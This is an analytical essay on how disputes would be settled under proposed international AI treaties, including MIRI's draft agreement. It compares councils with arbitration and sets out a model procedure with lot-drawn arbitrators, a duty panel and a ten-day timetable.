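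Under the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024), states are to settle disputes "through negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice", which can include a meeting of all the member governments. Arbitration is possible only if both sides agree to it after the dispute has begun, so a respondent can block it by declining. The convention also excludes national defence, lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use, so many of the disputes that worry governments most would fall outside it.

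The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, has published a much stricter draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban AI training above a fixed amount of computation. An Executive Council would govern the coalition, with only those two countries as members at first.

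Under Article XI of the draft, a state with a concern notifies the state it suspects, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that does not resolve the matter, the complainant can ask the Executive Council to help adjudicate. If the Council finds a violation, it can require the state to give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which may include military action against AI hardware.

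The drafters borrowed this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for a reply. They shortened this to five days because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even that may be too long. The Convention also encourages governments to refer cases to the ICJ, but Article XI of the AI treaty mentions no court.

MIRI's *Summary* covers all fifteen articles of the draft treaty and describes no tribunal. It says that the Council "may serve as a neutral arbitrator", but it is hard to see the Council as neutral when one of its members is the respondent. The Council acts by consensus, and the draft does not exclude an accused member from the decision. If China complained about an American training run, the United States could block a finding against itself. Either country could also block a finding against a third country.

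*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, has the same Article XI, but its 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. The council decides most questions by majority, so an accused state has no veto. Ten members must be present, so an accused state on the council could prevent a meeting only if five other members also stayed away.

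Both versions have another gap, similar to the one in NAFTA's panel rules. A state must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but the inspectors need its approval. The technical staff are supposed to keep lists of approved people, but the article on inspections has no rule for a state that approves nobody.

| Text | Who settles a dispute | Can the respondent prevent a decision? | Rules for appointing arbitrators |
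|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | the two sides, by a method both accept | yes | none |
| MIRI draft with a two-member council | the United States and China, by consensus | yes, if it is one of them or one of them protects it | none |
| MIRI draft with a 15-member council | the council, by majority | not alone | none |

No public proposal from 2026 appears to fill this gap. In September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that he wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article about designing AI agents to refuse instructions that would break a treaty, does discuss special arbitral or adjudicatory bodies, as a way to settle how the agents should interpret such a treaty.

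### What is different about AI disputes

A slow tribunal could have worse consequences under an AI treaty than under a trade agreement. Scher and colleagues chose deadlines of hours and days, hoping governments would wait for a ruling before taking Protective Actions. Suppose the listed sites in the treaty between states A and B are data centres, and A suspects B of using one of them to train an AI system larger than the treaty allows. If A expects to wait months for a tribunal, it has more reason to sabotage that data centre.

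How fast the tribunal must be depends on what B is doing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took around four months. The law of the sea convention allows 104 days for forming a tribunal, which is most of that time. Finke also puts American AI models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, less than half the time Mexico waited for a NAFTA panel before it retaliated. But B could start a forbidden training run in an existing data centre, and it could delete the records in minutes. Someone therefore needs the power to order B, within a day or two, to keep its records, even if the final ruling takes much longer.

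Independent experts are also scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced systems. These people know the most about those systems, but they may work for the companies whose conduct is in dispute. The pool is much larger if an arbitrator only has to understand expert evidence. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and experienced judges could sit with technical advisers.

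Many well-known experts have also taken public positions on AI. Hundreds of prominent people signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A government accused of reckless AI development could challenge any of them for bias, as Russia successfully did with two arbitrators who had backed a declaration on the war.

Some of the evidence will be secret. A's suspicion may rest on satellite images or an informant, and Scher and colleagues note that intelligence-sharing arrangements commonly forbid passing information on without permission from the agency that supplied it. B may have military secrets in the same data centre. If arbitrators need a security clearance from B, B can block the tribunal by refusing to clear anyone.

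Finally, Washington and Beijing may not trust the same appointing authority. China boycotted a tribunal on which the ITLOS President had appointed most of the arbitrators, and either government can veto a candidate for UN Secretary-General. The United States would probably not let the head of the new World AI Cooperation Organization choose arbitrators either. In July 2026, 29 countries agreed to establish the organisation, with its headquarters in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders.

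MIRI's draft has the United States and China jointly appoint a Director-General. Both would trust the person they chose, but either could leave the post empty by withholding consent. Selection by lot is safer because the official running the draw doesn't choose anyone, so both governments need only trust that the draw is fair.

### A model procedure

The following procedure is this reference's own construction. No government or institution has proposed it, though most of its parts come from existing treaties.

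1. A state that joins the treaty consents to arbitrate any dispute about it. The tribunal decides objections to its own jurisdiction.
2. The tribunal has five members. Each side appoints one, and a lot selects three neutral members, the first of whom presides.
3. The treaty comes with a roster of 60 people. Governments nominate equal shares of it, and no government needs another's approval for its nominees. Members stay on the roster until a successor joins. If a government does not replace a departing member within 30 days, the PCA Secretary-General does.
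4. Each person on the roster keeps a public entry up to date, listing employers, research funding, investments and availability. Nobody may serve who has worked for a leading AI company or either government in the past three years. Nationals of the two sides cannot be neutral members.
5. Arbitrators promise to keep evidence confidential, but they do not need a security clearance from any government.
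6. Each government names a standing arbitrator when it joins, who takes its seat if it appoints nobody else in time.
7. Each side may strike two names from the roster before the draw. The strikes do not count if they would leave fewer than seven eligible people.
8. The PCA Secretary-General holds the draw. If he misses the deadline or is a national of either side, the task passes to the President of the ICJ, or to the Vice-President if the President is a national of either side. If neither office acts, the complainant holds the draw in public.
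9. The draw also selects three reserves. When a neutral seat becomes vacant for any reason, including removal for bias, the next reserve takes it the following day. A government may replace its own arbitrator once, within three days. After that, a reserve takes the seat.
10. Every January, a separate draw selects a duty panel of three people from the roster, who stay until the next panel takes over. The duty panel can order governments to preserve evidence before a tribunal exists. It also decides challenges for bias and objections to the tribunal's formation within five days, while the tribunal continues its work.
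11. Three members, at least two of them neutral, are enough for a meeting. A finding that a state broke the treaty always needs three votes.
12. Either side may advance the other's share of the fees and recover it in the award.
13. A state that withdraws from the treaty remains bound in any case that began before its withdrawal took effect.

The roster has 60 names, twice as many as NAFTA's, because so many AI experts have conflicts of interest. Suppose a fifth of the people on a roster are nationals of the two sides or sit on the duty panel, and only one in four of the rest is available and free of conflicts. A roster of 30 then has about a 12% chance of producing fewer than four usable names, the number needed to fill the neutral seats and the respondent's seat if it is empty. With 60 names, the chance falls below 0.1%. The one-in-four figure is an assumption, and the calculation treats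 each person's availability as independent. If names still run out, whoever conducts the draw must add new ones.

If only two governments join the treaty, each nominates half the roster. In about 24% of draws, all three neutral members would come from the same government's nominees. A better rule would draw one neutral member from each half, and the president from a short list that both governments approve before ratification.

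The rule on bias should also address public statements. It should disqualify anyone who has publicly given an opinion about the dispute itself or about whether the respondent cheats, but not someone who has given only a general opinion about the risks of AI. Without that distinction, B could remove many of the people best able to understand the evidence.

The three-vote rule prevents an absence from making it easier to find a violation.

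### The timetable

Day 0 is the day A delivers its notice to the address B has registered under the treaty. Returning the notice, as China did with the Philippines' notice, does not let B delay the process.

| Day | What happens | If B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A sends the notice, appoints its arbitrator and pays its share of the fees | the periods start anyway |
| 1–2 | the duty panel can order B to preserve records | the panel can act without hearing B, and the tribunal reviews the order later |
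| 5 | B appoints its arbitrator, and both sides strike names | B's standing arbitrator is next in line, and B strikes nobody |
| 6 | the PCA Secretary-General holds the draw | the draw also fills B's seat if its standing arbitrator has not accepted |
| 8 | the ICJ President holds the draw if the Secretary-General has not | the same |
| 9 | A holds the draw if neither office has | the same |
| 10 | last day for the tribunal to take office | the same |

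If A first had to give B five days to explain itself, as in MIRI's draft, the tribunal would be in place 15 days after A raised its concern. Nobody has to request any of these steps, so a hesitant complainant cannot delay them. The two sides can agree to pause, but only in writing and until a fixed date.

These periods are much shorter than those in the treaties they are based on, and even the USMCA's panels formed late. Governments could double every period and still have a tribunal within three weeks. The duty panel makes the longer wait less risky because it can protect the evidence in the meantime.

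### Testing the model against known tactics

The table compares what happened under earlier rules with what the same tactic would achieve here.

| Respondent's tactic | What earlier experience showed | Effect under the model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to sign a special agreement | under older treaties, a case could not start | stopped, because a state consents when it joins |
| Appoint nobody | nobody could fill the seat under the 1947 peace treaties | stopped, with the seat filled by day 10 |
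| Reject every neutral candidate | NAFTA set no limit on vetoes | stopped, because each side has only two strikes |
| Let the roster lapse | NAFTA had a full roster for only three years | stopped, because members stay until replaced |
| Stay away from the draw | the CPTPP lets the complainant draw alone | stopped |
| Press the appointing authority not to act | the World Bank paused appointments for almost six years in the Indus dispute | shortened to three days |
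| Have its own arbitrator resign | the law of the sea convention lets a state start again each time | shortened to three days the first time and one day after that |
| Challenge neutral members for bias | two seats stayed empty for 155 days in Ukraine's case | shortened to one day for each seat |
| Refuse to elect judges | one government closed the WTO's Appellate Body | stopped, because nobody elects the arbitrators |
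| Withhold fees | no documented case above | stopped, if the complainant can afford both shares |
| Withdraw from the case or the treaty | the tribunal continued after Russia left Ukraine's case | stopped, though the state may ignore the ruling |

The weakest of these protections is the one against challenges for bias. B could challenge all three neutral members and then each reserve who replaced them. The tribunal would keep working, but the duty panel would have to issue a decision every few days, and B might fairly win some of the challenges. If the reserves ran out, the official would have to hold another draw. A time limit would help. B would have three days from an arbitrator's appointment to object to anything in their public entry, and after that could raise only new facts.

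B could also challenge all three members of the duty panel. Any other body asked to rule on those challenges could be challenged in the same way, so the model has to let the panel rule on them itself. This is a weakness, but a smaller one than in Ukraine's case, because the duty panel does not decide the underlying dispute.

If both outside offices failed to act, A would run the draw. A could be tempted to cheat, so the treaty should use sealed envelopes, as the CPTPP does, and let any member government watch. B could make A's draw unnecessary by helping to persuade either office to act. Before the treaty is signed, both offices should also confirm that they will accept the task.

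No appointment rule can make B open its data centre or hand over its records. B could cooperate with every appointment and then tell the tribunal that all the important evidence is secret. The tribunal could treat the refusal as evidence against B, but a government with real military secrets in the building would refuse too.

### Objections to automatic appointment

The United States and China may refuse to join a treaty with such a clause. Governments declined to be bound by the International Law Commission's similar rules in the 1950s, and both countries have since resisted tribunals they disliked. Finke expects governments to see a council of AI experts as a limit on their sovereignty if its view of the risks could differ from theirs, which would make them less likely to join. They would probably feel the same about a tribunal.

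On the other hand, both countries accepted WTO rules that let the Director-General fill every seat on a panel. Trade is less sensitive than national security, but Finke points out that governments accepted nuclear inspections because they thought the danger was severe. A government worried enough to limit its own AI development might accept an arbitrator it did not choose. Negotiators could start with a narrower clause, covering only questions such as whether B reported a training run or admitted inspectors. If some states reject even that, negotiators could put the clause in an optional protocol for the others to use among themselves, as WTO members did with their substitute for the Appellate Body.

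This objection may still be right about the two most important countries. If the only alternative is no treaty, a treaty with inspections but no tribunal could still be worth having. But it would give its members no way to get a binding ruling against an unwilling state.

A second objection is that a ruling has less authority if the respondent did not choose any of the arbitrators. China and Russia both rejected tribunals formed without them. Authority matters more for an AI treaty because, as Finke argues, a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. If other governments think the tribunal was unfair, a ruling against B will do little damage to B's reputation.

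Having a standing arbitrator partly addresses this. Even if B ignores the notice, the arbitrator it named when it joined the treaty can fill B's seat, unless that person refuses. B also nominated some of the roster, and A did not choose the neutral members, though it could have under the USMCA. B may still reject the ruling, but it would find it harder to persuade other governments that A had picked the judges.

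Ten days may also be too short to find good arbitrators and check them for conflicts, as Mossop's quick departure from Ukraine's case suggests. A can spend months preparing before it sends the notice, while B has five days to respond.

The model moves most of this work to the period before a dispute, when people on the roster disclose their interests and B can take its time choosing its standing arbitrator. Some mistakes will still happen, because a person may buy shares in an AI company and forget to update their disclosure. With reserves already selected, such a mistake delays the case by only a day. The larger risk is that drawing lots selects three honest people who are poor at the job. Governments can reduce this risk only by nominating capable people, and they may nominate retired diplomats as a favour.

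The most serious objection is that a political council should decide security disputes. Its members have intelligence that they would never show to arbitrators, and they control the sanctions and forces that might stop B. Scher and colleagues designed their council to reflect that the United States and China hold most of the power over AI. A tribunal could also find too little evidence of a secret training run that was really under way, and B could then cite the ruling while it finished the run.

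A council is probably the better body for an emergency, but many disputes under such a treaty would be about what its words mean. MIRI's draft, for example, requires monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, if the chips are in one place or have a fast enough connection. Two governments could disagree in good faith about whether chips in neighbouring buildings form one group. Arbitrators with technical advice could settle that question without seeing any intelligence.

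The tribunal could also decide only whether B had broken the treaty, leaving the council to decide what to do about it. A finding of insufficient evidence should not stop A from asking for another inspection when it learns something new. In MIRI's two-member council, the United States or China could still veto a response to its own violation, but it could no longer prevent an official finding that the violation had occurred.

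That finding could matter most when the council is deadlocked. MIRI's draft lets a state take Protective Actions on "credible evidence", and the council reviews them only afterwards. If the United States and China disagree about the facts, each has to decide whether to use force based on its own intelligence. A tribunal formed in ten days might not settle the question in time, but it could order B to preserve its records and ask B to admit an inspector whom neither side had chosen.
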